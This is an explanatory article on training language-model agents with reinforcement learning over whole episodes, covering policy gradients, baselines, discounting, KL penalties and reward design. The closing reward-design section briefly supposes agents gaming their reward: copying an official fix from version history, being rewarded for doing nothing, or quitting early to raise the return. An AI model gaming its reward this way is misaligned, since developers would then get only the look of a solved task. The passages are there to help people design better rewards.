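# Training language-model agents on whole episodes: trajectory rewards, policy gradients and credit assignment

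## Agent episodes and how reinforcement learning uses them

A language-model agent is a large language model that can act in an environment, such as a computer terminal, a web browser or a simulated house. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next command. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from examples of correct behavior. An agent trained this way attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the outputs in the better attempts more probable.

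### The parts of an episode

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces them one at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. An agent's output is a sequence of tokens, and the environment responds only after the sequence is complete. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from TextWorld, a family of text adventure games, in which the model writes "go south" and the game returns "You are in front of a garden". The model's output is the action and the game's reply is the observation. Together they are one turn, which many papers call a step.

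Most agents also write out some reasoning before they act. A typical example comes from ALFWorld, a widely used benchmark of household chores in text form. *SAPO* (2026) describes a format for it in which each output contains reasoning and a command, in separate pairs of tags, and only the command is sent to the simulated house. Training also acts on the reasoning, because the model wrote it.

The history (h) is all the information the model receives before it produces its next output. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), the coding agent's history contains the bug report and every earlier command with its result. The ALFWorld prompts in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) include less of the past. They contain the task, the current observation, a list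 of permitted actions and only the most recent few turns. Even a complete history doesn't capture the full state of the environment. A coding agent's environment includes the whole file system and every running process, but the agent has access only to what its commands have printed.

An episode is one complete run on a task, from the instruction to success, failure or a length limit. Its trajectory (τ) is the full record of the model's outputs and the environment's responses, in order.

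### How an episode differs from a single reply

Most early reinforcement learning for language models dealt with single replies. For example, the model received a mathematics problem and wrote one solution, and a program checked the answer. Golubev and colleagues call this a degenerate case of the multi-turn problem, in which the environment gives no feedback along the way. A single reply can still be long, but the model writes all of it without interruption. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per reply on a set of competition problems.

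An agent's trajectory contains both text the model wrote and text its tools returned, such as file listings, error messages and web pages. The tool results influence what the model writes next, but there is no point in training it to produce them, so training code has to keep the two kinds of text apart. In the coding experiments of *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), for instance, tool results count toward an episode's token budget, but the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) covers only the tokens that the model generated.

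An agent's actions also have consequences outside the text. A model that makes an algebra mistake can correct it two lines later, but an agent that deletes a file has to work without that file unless it finds a way to restore it.

The same model produces different episodes from the same starting point because it samples its tokens, and the environment may add more randomness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small models on four tasks, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a given move always has the same result, and Frozen Lake, a grid-crossing game in which the result can vary. In software engineering, randomness is mostly a nuisance. Golubev and colleagues ran the tests for their candidate tasks 50 times and threw out tasks whose results varied, usually because of calls to outside services or floating-point inaccuracies.

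Finally, the score often comes only at the end of the episode. Some environments, such as text games, can give a reward after each turn, but a coding agent more commonly gets a single score of 1 if its finished patch passes the tests and 0 if not. That score doesn't identify which of the agent's many actions contributed to the success or failure, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

### One bug, four runs

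Suppose a coding agent receives a report that a program rejects February 29 as a date. It attempts the task four times, with at most 12 turns per attempt, and always starts from the same report and a fresh copy of the same code.

| Run | What the agent does | Turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs the failing test, lists the project's files, searches for the date-checking function and finds its name in two of them. At turn 4 it corrects the file that defines the function; at turn 5 it submits. | 5 | 1 |
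| B | Takes a different route from the first turn and never finds the fault. | 12 (limit) | 0 |
| C | Repeats A's first three turns exactly, then at turn 4 edits the wrong file, one that only calls the function. It never recovers. | 12 (limit) | 0 |
| D | Takes another route of its own from the first turn, also without success. | 12 (limit) | 0 |

Run C repeats Run A's first three turns exactly, including the observations, so the agent has the same history in both runs when it reaches turn 4. The zero reward for running out of turns follows common practice. For example, *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ends a coding episode with no reward as soon as it exhausts its turn or token budget.

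The policy (π) is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given the history. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At turn 4, the policy gave some probability to both the correct edit and the wrong one, and sampling happened to pick the correct edit in Run A and the wrong one in Run C. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the network.

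A rollout is a trajectory that the policy generates for use in training. Several rollouts of one task from the same start form a group, such as the four in the table. The return (R) is the total reward of a trajectory, which in this example is the 1 or 0 at the end.

Returns alone are a crude guide to how strongly to adjust the model, because success on a bug that the agent usually fails to fix is more informative than success on one it nearly always fixes. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. The difference is the advantage (A), which sets the direction and size of the update. One simple baseline is the group's mean return, which is 0.25 here, so Run A has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the other runs has an advantage of −0.25. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with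 a negative one.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

Training repeats a cycle in which the current policy generates rollouts, a program scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to update the weights. The updated policy then generates the next rollouts.

Golubev and colleagues ran this cycle on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. In each iteration of the first of two stages, the team ran the agent ten times on each of 300 problems, for 3,000 episodes. They scored the resulting patches with the tests, compared scores within each group of ten, and took two to eight optimizer steps. The full training took more than 100 iterations. Before it began, the team fine-tuned the raw model, which often got the format of its commands wrong. They ran it on the training problems, kept 6,548 successful trajectories and trained it to imitate them. Such a warm-up makes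 sense because this kind of training has nothing to reinforce if the policy never succeeds.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever all the runs in a group get the same score. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. Because of such groups, a coding run in *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) had to collect 1,393 rollouts on average to get the minimum of 1,024 usable ones it needed for each update.

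Generating episodes is also slow. Yao and He used four machines with eight GPUs each, three for generating rollouts and one for training, and an iteration took 22.4 minutes on average. The training machine spent about a quarter of that time waiting for rollouts. Part of the delay came from the environment, because at any moment roughly a third of the agent sessions were waiting for a command to finish.

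In a strictly synchronous system like that of Golubev and colleagues, the slowest episode in a batch delays everything else. Many newer systems overlap the stages. Liu and colleagues let their model servers continue generating during an update and send them the new weights as soon as these are ready. The drawback is that a long episode can begin under one policy and end under another that is several updates newer.

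### From REINFORCE to multi-turn agents

The basic method is much older than language models. Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE in 1992, which samples actions and adjusts the probability of each in proportion to the return. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, limits how far a single batch of data can move the policy. It usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second learned model that predicts the return still to come. PPO became the standard way to train chatbots on human preferences. In 2024, Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath, a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline instead of a critic, which is typically as large as the policy model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Removing the critic saves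 a good deal of memory, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt. Researchers had already trained language models on multi-turn text games with older algorithms, and Zhang dates the current phase of work on agents from ArCHer, a two-level method of early 2024 that uses a critic. Wang and colleagues applied both PPO and GRPO to whole trajectories in April 2025. On several tasks, performance rose at first and then collapsed, an early sign that methods for single replies might not carry over unchanged.

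Golubev and colleagues soon raised their model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, from 11% to 39%. The warm-up accounted for about the first nine points of that gain. By October 2026, Liu and colleagues had raised the success rate of a model with only 4 billion parameters from 47.4% to 65.0% on a 483-problem subset of the same benchmark. The results are not directly comparable because the later work started from a much newer model and used different tools.

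### How long episodes are

Episode length varies widely between environments. Wang and colleagues stopped their episodes after five turns. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) report in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that an ALFWorld episode can reach 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens.

For coding agents, Zhang cites a setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The turn count is plausible. Coding agents in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) averaged 66 to 77 turns, depending on the model and its training data. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median evaluation run on SWE-bench took 39 to 42 turns with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70 to 74 with a 550-billion-parameter one. The token count is more doubtful. Zhang attributes it to Wang and colleagues, whose four environments do not include software engineering. Because 131,072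 tokens (2 to the power of 17) is a very common upper limit on the length of a coding episode, the figure is probably safer to read as a limit than as an average.

The limits differ between projects, and sometimes within one. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the agent gets 60 turns per episode in training but 150 in evaluation, because each update needs several rollouts per task and shorter rollouts use less compute.

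| Coding agents in training | Turn limit | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, first stage | 40 | about 65,000 |
| Golubev and colleagues, second stage | 80 | about 131,000 |
| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* | 60 | 65,536 |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 131,072 |
| *Regularized Score Centering* | 200 | about 131,000 |

Episodes can be much shorter than the limit. Yao and He, who also capped episodes at 131,072 tokens, recorded the lengths of 15,323 coding rollouts. The median was 29,000 tokens; one rollout in ten exceeded 61,000, and one in a hundred exceeded 108,000. Rollouts of over 64,000 tokens made up only 7.7% of the rollouts but contained 19% of all the tokens.

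## The expected reward over trajectories and its gradient

Training aims to raise the average return over all the episodes that the policy might produce. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a model with those weights produces the trajectory $\tau$. The objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

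The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expectation, an average that weights each trajectory by its probability. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, $J$ is the success rate. The average also runs over tasks, because every trajectory begins with a task from the training set. An agent that solves 80% of the easy half of its tasks and 10% of the hard half has $J=0.45$.

Wang and colleagues compare this objective with the one for single replies, which is the expected reward of one output given one prompt. The formulas look almost the same, but for an agent, $p_\theta(\tau)$ also depends on how the environment responds.

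The weights appear in $p_\theta(\tau)$ but not in $R(\tau)$. Changing them makes some trajectories more likely and others less likely, but the reward for any particular trajectory stays the same. We can therefore train a coding agent without differentiating the test suite that computes its reward.

### The probability of a trajectory

Number the turns from 1 to $T$, and let $o_1$ be the task. At turn $t$ the model receives the history $h_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t)$ and writes the output $a_t$, and the environment returns the observation $o_{t+1}$. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the probability of the whole sequence as a product:

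$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(o_1)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The first factor is the probability of drawing this task. The factors $\pi_\theta$ are the policy's probabilities for its own outputs, and the factors $P$ are the environment's probabilities for its responses. In the February 29 bug example, Runs A and C have identical factors through the first three turns. They differ from turn 4 onward, where the policy samples a different edit in each run.

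The formula holds for episodes of different lengths. The model's choice to end an output or submit its work is part of the output, so it already has a probability under the policy. When a limit ends the episode, the stop has probability 1 and, as Ren and colleagues note, adds nothing to the gradient.

### Deriving the gradient

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the list of derivatives of $J$ with respect to each weight. A small step in its direction raises $J$ faster than an equally small step in any other. Since $R(\tau)$ doesn't depend on the weights, the derivative applies only to the probability:

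$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau).$$

This is correct but useless as it stands. The sum runs over every possible trajectory, and because its terms no longer contain the factor $p_\theta(\tau)$, sampling from the policy doesn't estimate it. The remedy is the log-derivative identity. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)/p_\theta(\tau)$, so $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$ equals $p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)$. Substituting this restores the missing factor:

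$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm also turns the product of probabilities into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau)=\log p(o_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The first and last terms don't contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. What remains is the policy gradient:

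$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

REINFORCE estimates this expectation by averaging the bracketed expression over sampled trajectories. Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$, which statisticians call the score, is the direction to move the weights to make the output $a_t$ more probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Williams with proving the result for episodes in 1992, and Richard Sutton and colleagues with independently proving it for the general discounted case in 2000.

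The environment still helps determine which trajectories occur, but the training code needs only samples of its behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the world in this setting as an "unknown, non-differentiable source of samples". An agent can therefore learn to use a compiler or a search engine without a model of how the tool works, as long as it can run the tool. This is also the formal reason for leaving tool results out of the loss.

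The cancellation assumes that the environment's behavior doesn't depend on the policy's weights. If the model being trained also played a simulated user, $P$ would depend on $\theta$ and its derivative would no longer be zero. Having a frozen copy of the model play the user avoids this problem.

### A two-turn example

The following case is small enough to compute by hand. An episode has two turns, each of which is either right or wrong, and the reward is 1 only if both are right. Each turn has its own parameter. The first is right with probability $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and the second with probability $\sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Both parameters start at 0, so each turn is right with probability 0.5 and

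$$J=\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2)=0.25.$$

The direct calculation uses the derivative of the sigmoid, $\sigma'(x)=\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is 0.25 at $x=0$. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is therefore $0.25\times0.5=0.125$.

The policy gradient gives the same number without using the formula for $J$. The score of a right first turn with respect to $\theta_1$ is $1-\sigma(\theta_1)=0.5$, and the score of a wrong one is $-\sigma(\theta_1)=-0.5$. The second turn doesn't involve $\theta_1$, so its score is zero. The four possible trajectories are equally likely.

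| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Probability | Return | Score for $\theta_1$ | Return × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| right | wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The average of the last column is $0.25\times0.5=0.125$. By symmetry, the derivative with respect to $\theta_2$ is also 0.125. One gradient ascent step with a step size of 1 raises the success rate from 25% to 28.2%.

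A real training run estimates the gradient from a limited sample of episodes instead of the full table, so the estimate is noisy. The standard deviation of the estimate from one episode is 0.217. Averaging four episodes reduces it to 0.108, which is nearly as large as the gradient itself. In about 32% of four-episode batches, all four episodes fail, so the estimate is exactly zero. With 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation is 0.007.

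### Acting on a history instead of the true state

A coding agent's history leaves out most of the file system, and a web agent never sees the database behind a page. Researchers model such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a hidden state and the agent receives only observations. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses this model for coding agents. The policy receives the visible history and writes one complete response. The environment then executes the response, returns an observation and moves to its next hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same kind of model for agents that carry out users' requests through software interfaces.

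Let $s_t$ be the hidden state at turn $t$. The joint probability of the trajectory and the hidden states is

$$p(s_1,o_1)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1},o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The hidden states appear only in environment factors, which don't contain $\theta$. The policy factors are the same as before, because the model chose each output from the history alone. The derivation therefore still holds, and we don't need to know or estimate the hidden states. The reward may also depend on them, as when a test runs code in a file that the agent never opened.

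Partial observation can limit the best achievable success rate. If two situations produce the same prompt, the policy must use the same action probabilities in both, even if the best actions differ. This is a drawback of prompts that include only the most recent turns, such as the ALFWorld prompts in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization*. The gradient is still the correct gradient of $J$ for a policy that receives those shortened prompts.

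Learning from observations alone predates language-model agents. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) introduced GPOMDP, which estimates the gradient of the average reward by simulation. According to *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, which describes the same algorithm, GPOMDP works from a single continuous run without access to the underlying state and stores only two numbers per policy parameter. Its estimate is biased because the run never ends and the algorithm has to discount older actions, not because the state is hidden. The bias disappears as the discount factor approaches 1, and estimates from complete episodes don't need the discounting.

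### What drops out of the average

The policy gradient multiplies the score of every output by the full return, including any reward the agent earned before producing that output. An output can't affect those earlier rewards, and a short proof shows that they have no effect on the expected gradient.

Let $b$ be any quantity whose value is fixed before the model samples its output at turn $t$. Given the history, $b$ is a constant, so the expected product of $b$ and the score is

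$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]
&=b\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)}\\
&=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)\\
&=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line follows because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, whatever the weights are. Since the product averages to zero for every history, it averages to zero overall. The quantity $b$ can also depend on the hidden state, because the model samples its output without access to that state.

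Let $r_k$ be the reward after turn $k$, so that $R(\tau)=r_1+\dots+r_T$. At turn $t$ the rewards $r_1$ to $r_{t-1}$ are already fixed, and the proof allows them to be dropped. What is left is the reward-to-go, $G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T$. The proof also allows the subtraction of a baseline $b_t$, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(G_t-b_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

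*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to remove past rewards. The change matters when the environment gives rewards during the episode. If a text game gives a point for finding a key at turn 2 and nothing afterwards, the outputs from turn 3 onward have a reward-to-go of 0 instead of a return of 1. When the only reward comes at the end, however, $G_t$ equals $R$ at every turn, so using reward-to-go doesn't help. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out this equality for tokens in a single reply, and it also holds for turns.

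The group mean of the four bug-fixing runs violates the condition that $b$ is fixed before the action, because it includes each run's own return, which depends on that run's actions. The proof therefore doesn't cover this baseline without some adjustment.

The proof also shows that a poor baseline can add noise to the gradient without biasing it. Mishra and colleagues consider a task with rewards at every turn and compare the true advantage of an action with a cruder quantity, the total return minus the expected return at the start. They show that the two differ by the rewards already earned plus the change in expected future reward since the start. They call this difference a bias that grows with the number of turns, and conclude that GRPO is inherently a single-turn method. The algebra is right, but both extra terms are fixed before the action, so they contribute nothing to the expected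 gradient. With the exact expected return as the baseline, they add noise and leave the gradient unbiased. That noise may well be a serious practical problem in long episodes, but more samples or a better baseline would reduce it, whereas more samples would not remove a bias.

Most baselines exist to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. In the two-turn example, subtracting the expected return of 0.25 changes the four products for $\theta_1$ from 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. The average is still 0.125, but the variance of a single-episode estimate falls from 0.047 to 0.031.

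Subtracting a baseline doesn't always lower the variance, though. Mishra and colleagues describe the expected return from the current state as the baseline that minimizes variance, which is true only under extra conditions. Suppose that each turn of the example is right with probability 0.9. Without a baseline, the variance for $\theta_1$ is 0.0015. Subtracting the expected return of 0.81 raises it to 0.047, about 30 times as much. The rare episodes with a wrong first turn have a large negative score of −0.9, but without a baseline they contribute nothing because their return is 0. Subtracting the baseline multiplies their score by −0.81 instead, which produces occasional large updates. The best constant baseline here is 0.09, because the optimal baseline gives more weight to returns from episodes with scores of large magnitude.

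### State values, action values and per-turn advantages

The baseline can differ from turn to turn, which makes it possible to compare an action with what the policy usually achieves from the same point. Three quantities express the comparison:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(h)&=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid h_t=h],\\
Q(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid h_t=h,\,a_t=a],\\
A(h,a)&=Q(h,a)-V(h).
\end{aligned}$$

The state value $V(h)$ is the expected reward still to come when the policy continues from history $h$. The action value $Q(h,a)$ is the same expectation when the next output is $a$ and the policy continues from there. The per-turn advantage is $Q(h,a) - V(h)$. When the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful episode, $V$ and $Q$ are probabilities of success.

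Runs A and C have the same history at the start of turn 4. Suppose that from there the policy edits the correct file 60% of the time, and that it succeeds in 90% of cases after the correct edit and 10% after the wrong one. Then $V=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$, so the correct edit has an advantage of 0.32 and the wrong one −0.48. Weighted by their probabilities, these sum to zero, as advantages do at every history.

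Averaging $G_t$ over everything that can happen after an output gives $Q$, and $V$ is a permissible baseline because it depends only on the history. The policy gradient therefore has a per-turn form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

The two-turn example shows how much exact advantages would help. At the start, $V$ is 0.25. A right first turn raises the chance of success to 0.5 and a wrong one reduces it to 0, so the advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. Multiplied by scores of 0.5 and −0.5, they give 0.125 in every episode, so a single episode gives the exact derivative for $\theta_1$. At the second turn, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 if the first turn was right. If the first turn was wrong, both are zero, because the episode can no longer succeed. The estimate for $\theta_2$ still varies between episodes, but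 its variance is only 0.016. For real agents, the exact values are unknown, and training a critic to predict $V$ introduces errors of its own.

Advantages also account for the whole difference between two policies. Ren and colleagues prove a version of a known result for a policy $\pi$ and a replacement $\pi'$:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h_t,\,a_t\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(h_t,a_t)\big].$$

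In the two-turn example, a perfect replacement policy would have an advantage of 0.25 at the first turn and 0.5 at the second. These add up to 0.75, the difference between a 25% and a 100% success rate. The histories on the right-hand side come from the new policy, but training has samples only from the old one. Ren and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the error from using the old histories instead, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns and with the square of the change in the policy.

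### One action, several turns or thousands of tokens

So far an action has been one complete output, but the same trajectory can be divided differently. At one extreme, the entire trajectory is a single action that receives a single reward. At the other, every token is an action. Let $w_{t,j}$ be the $j$-th token of the output at turn $t$, $w_{t,<j}$ the tokens before it, and $n_t$ the number of tokens in the output. Because the probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithms add:

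$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w_{t,j}\mid h_t,w_{t,<j}).$$

For instance, an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36, and $\log 0.36$ is the sum of the three tokens' log-probabilities. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens in Run A, we can count them as one action, five turns or 1,000 tokens. The update is exactly the same in all three cases if every log-probability is multiplied by the same return. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, write the multi-turn gradient as a double sum over turns and tokens, with a separate advantage for each token.

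Ren and colleagues list the conditions under which turns and tokens are equivalent. The reward and stopping rule must be the same, there must be no discount, and the tokens must reproduce the outputs without loss.

How a trajectory is divided into actions matters when a method adds something that depends on the division. A baseline may be a single number for the trajectory or a different one for every turn or token. All of these leave the expected gradient unchanged if they meet the condition in the proof, but the gradient estimates differ in how noisy they are. Clipping, which limits how far an update can change an action's probability, also depends on what counts as an action. If each of the 200 tokens in an output becomes 1% more probable, the output as a whole becomes more than seven times as probable. A limit of 20% would then affect the update if the whole output is one action, but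 not if each token is.

Such limits are part of methods that take several optimizer steps on the same samples. These methods maximize a surrogate, a stand-in for $J$ that corrects old samples for changes in the policy. Ren and colleagues prove that the gap between a surrogate built from turns and one built from tokens is at most proportional to the square of the largest change in any next-token distribution. The gap and its first derivative are therefore zero at the policy that generated the samples, which agrees with the equality above. The bound also grows with the square of the maximum output length. Ren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer turns, but an upper bound on the gap doesn't show that token-based training does worse.

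### What a discount does

Much of reinforcement learning uses a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The objective becomes

$$J_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\Big].$$

If an agent's only reward is 1 for success at the last turn, success at turn $T$ gives a discounted return of $\gamma^{T-1}$, so slower successes are worth less. With $\gamma=0.99$, success at turn 70 is worth 0.50. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time in 70 turns would score 0.30, while one that succeeds 50% of the time in 10 turns would score 0.46. The discounted objective therefore favors the less reliable agent, which may be what a developer wants if turns are expensive, but not if the goal is the highest success rate.

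Discounting per token also penalizes long outputs. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, an action 10,000 tokens before the final reward receives 37% of it, even if those tokens span only two or three turns.

Many implementations discount only part of the gradient. The correct gradient of $J_\gamma$ discounts the rewards that follow turn $t$ and also multiplies the term for that turn by $\gamma^{t-1}$. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight omitted the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, and only one of the associated papers acknowledged the omission.

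Nota and Thomas then proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, using an example nearly identical to the two-turn one here. With $\gamma=0.9$, the correct discounted gradient at the starting point is 0.1125 for both parameters. The update without the outer factor is 0.1125 for $\theta_1$ and 0.125 for $\theta_2$. If these two components were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, the rate at which the first changes with $\theta_2$ would equal the rate at which the second changes with $\theta_1$. The rates are 0.05625 and 0.0625, so no such function exists.

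Nota and Thomas also construct a task in which the update without the outer factor drives the policy toward always choosing the worse of two actions. That action is worse in both the short and the long run, and a single parameter controls the choice in every state. They used $\gamma=0$ for simplicity and note that similar cases exist for 0.99 or higher when the horizon is long. The shared parameter is relevant to language models, which use the same weights at every turn. Still, these are constructed tasks, and Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods omitting the factor have remained effective in practice for reasons nobody has fully explained.

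Setting $\gamma=1$ removes the problem and is usual in language-model training. Shen and colleagues explain that a discount below 1 is necessary for convergence when a process can run forever, but text generation always ends. Wang and colleagues used $\gamma=1$ for multi-turn PPO. According to Shen and colleagues, some chatbot implementations keep a value slightly below 1 inside the advantage estimator to reduce noise, but leave the final reward undiscounted.

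### What a KL penalty does

Developers often want the model to improve at a task without drifting too far from its starting behavior. A common method subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. Over whole trajectories the objective becomes

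$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}\Big].$$

The environment's probabilities are the same under both models and cancel in the ratio, so the penalty also requires no model of the environment.

The penalty depends on $\theta$, unlike the task reward. Differentiating it directly adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)]$, which is zero by the baseline proof with $b=1$. Training code can therefore compute the penalty once from the samples, hold it fixed and treat it as part of the reward. Shen and colleagues report that PPO for chatbots includes the penalty in the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term.

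A penalty changes the best policy as well as the updates that lead to it. In the two-turn example, let the reference model be the starting policy, which gets each turn right half the time. The first update is the same as before, because the penalty has zero gradient when the policy and the reference model are identical. Without a penalty, further training moves the success rate toward 100%. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy gets each turn right about 84% of the time and succeeds in about 71% of episodes.

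## How an episode gets its reward, and what that reward leaves open

The gradient formula takes $R(\tau)$ as given, but somebody has to write the program that computes it. Training increases whatever that program measures, whether or not the developer wanted it.

### Ways of scoring an episode

A coding agent's reward usually comes from tests that the agent can't see. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage built such tasks for a 250-billion-parameter model. Upstage collected proposed code changes from repositories in 18 programming languages and kept a task only if the tests failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix. A test that passes on the broken code would reward an agent for doing nothing. Upstage also deleted each repository's version history, where an agent could have found and copied the official fix.

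When a task has a short answer, such as a name or a number, a program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. A strict comparison can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer found through careful research.

Tasks that change records in an outside system need a check on the final state of that system. To generate this check, Upstage's pipeline makes a change, records the effects and writes tests for them. It writes the task afterwards, as an instruction for an agent to make the same change.

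Office work, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, rarely has a single right result. For such work, Upstage uses a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. Simple programs check the mechanical criteria, and a language model judges the rest.

Other environments give rewards during the episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards from each turn. Developers often add penalties for length or bad format. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid puzzle in which pushing a block into a hole adds 1 to the return and every move subtracts 0.01. The penalty encourages short solutions, but it also makes the return negative for any success that takes more than 100 moves. If a puzzle needed that many moves, an agent that could quit at the start would get a higher return by quitting.

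All-or-nothing scoring treats a patch that passes 19 of 20 tests like one that passes none. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give partial credit instead. Their agents build prediction models, and the reward is

$$R=0.1f+0.3v+0.1m+0.2b+0.2s+0.1g.$$

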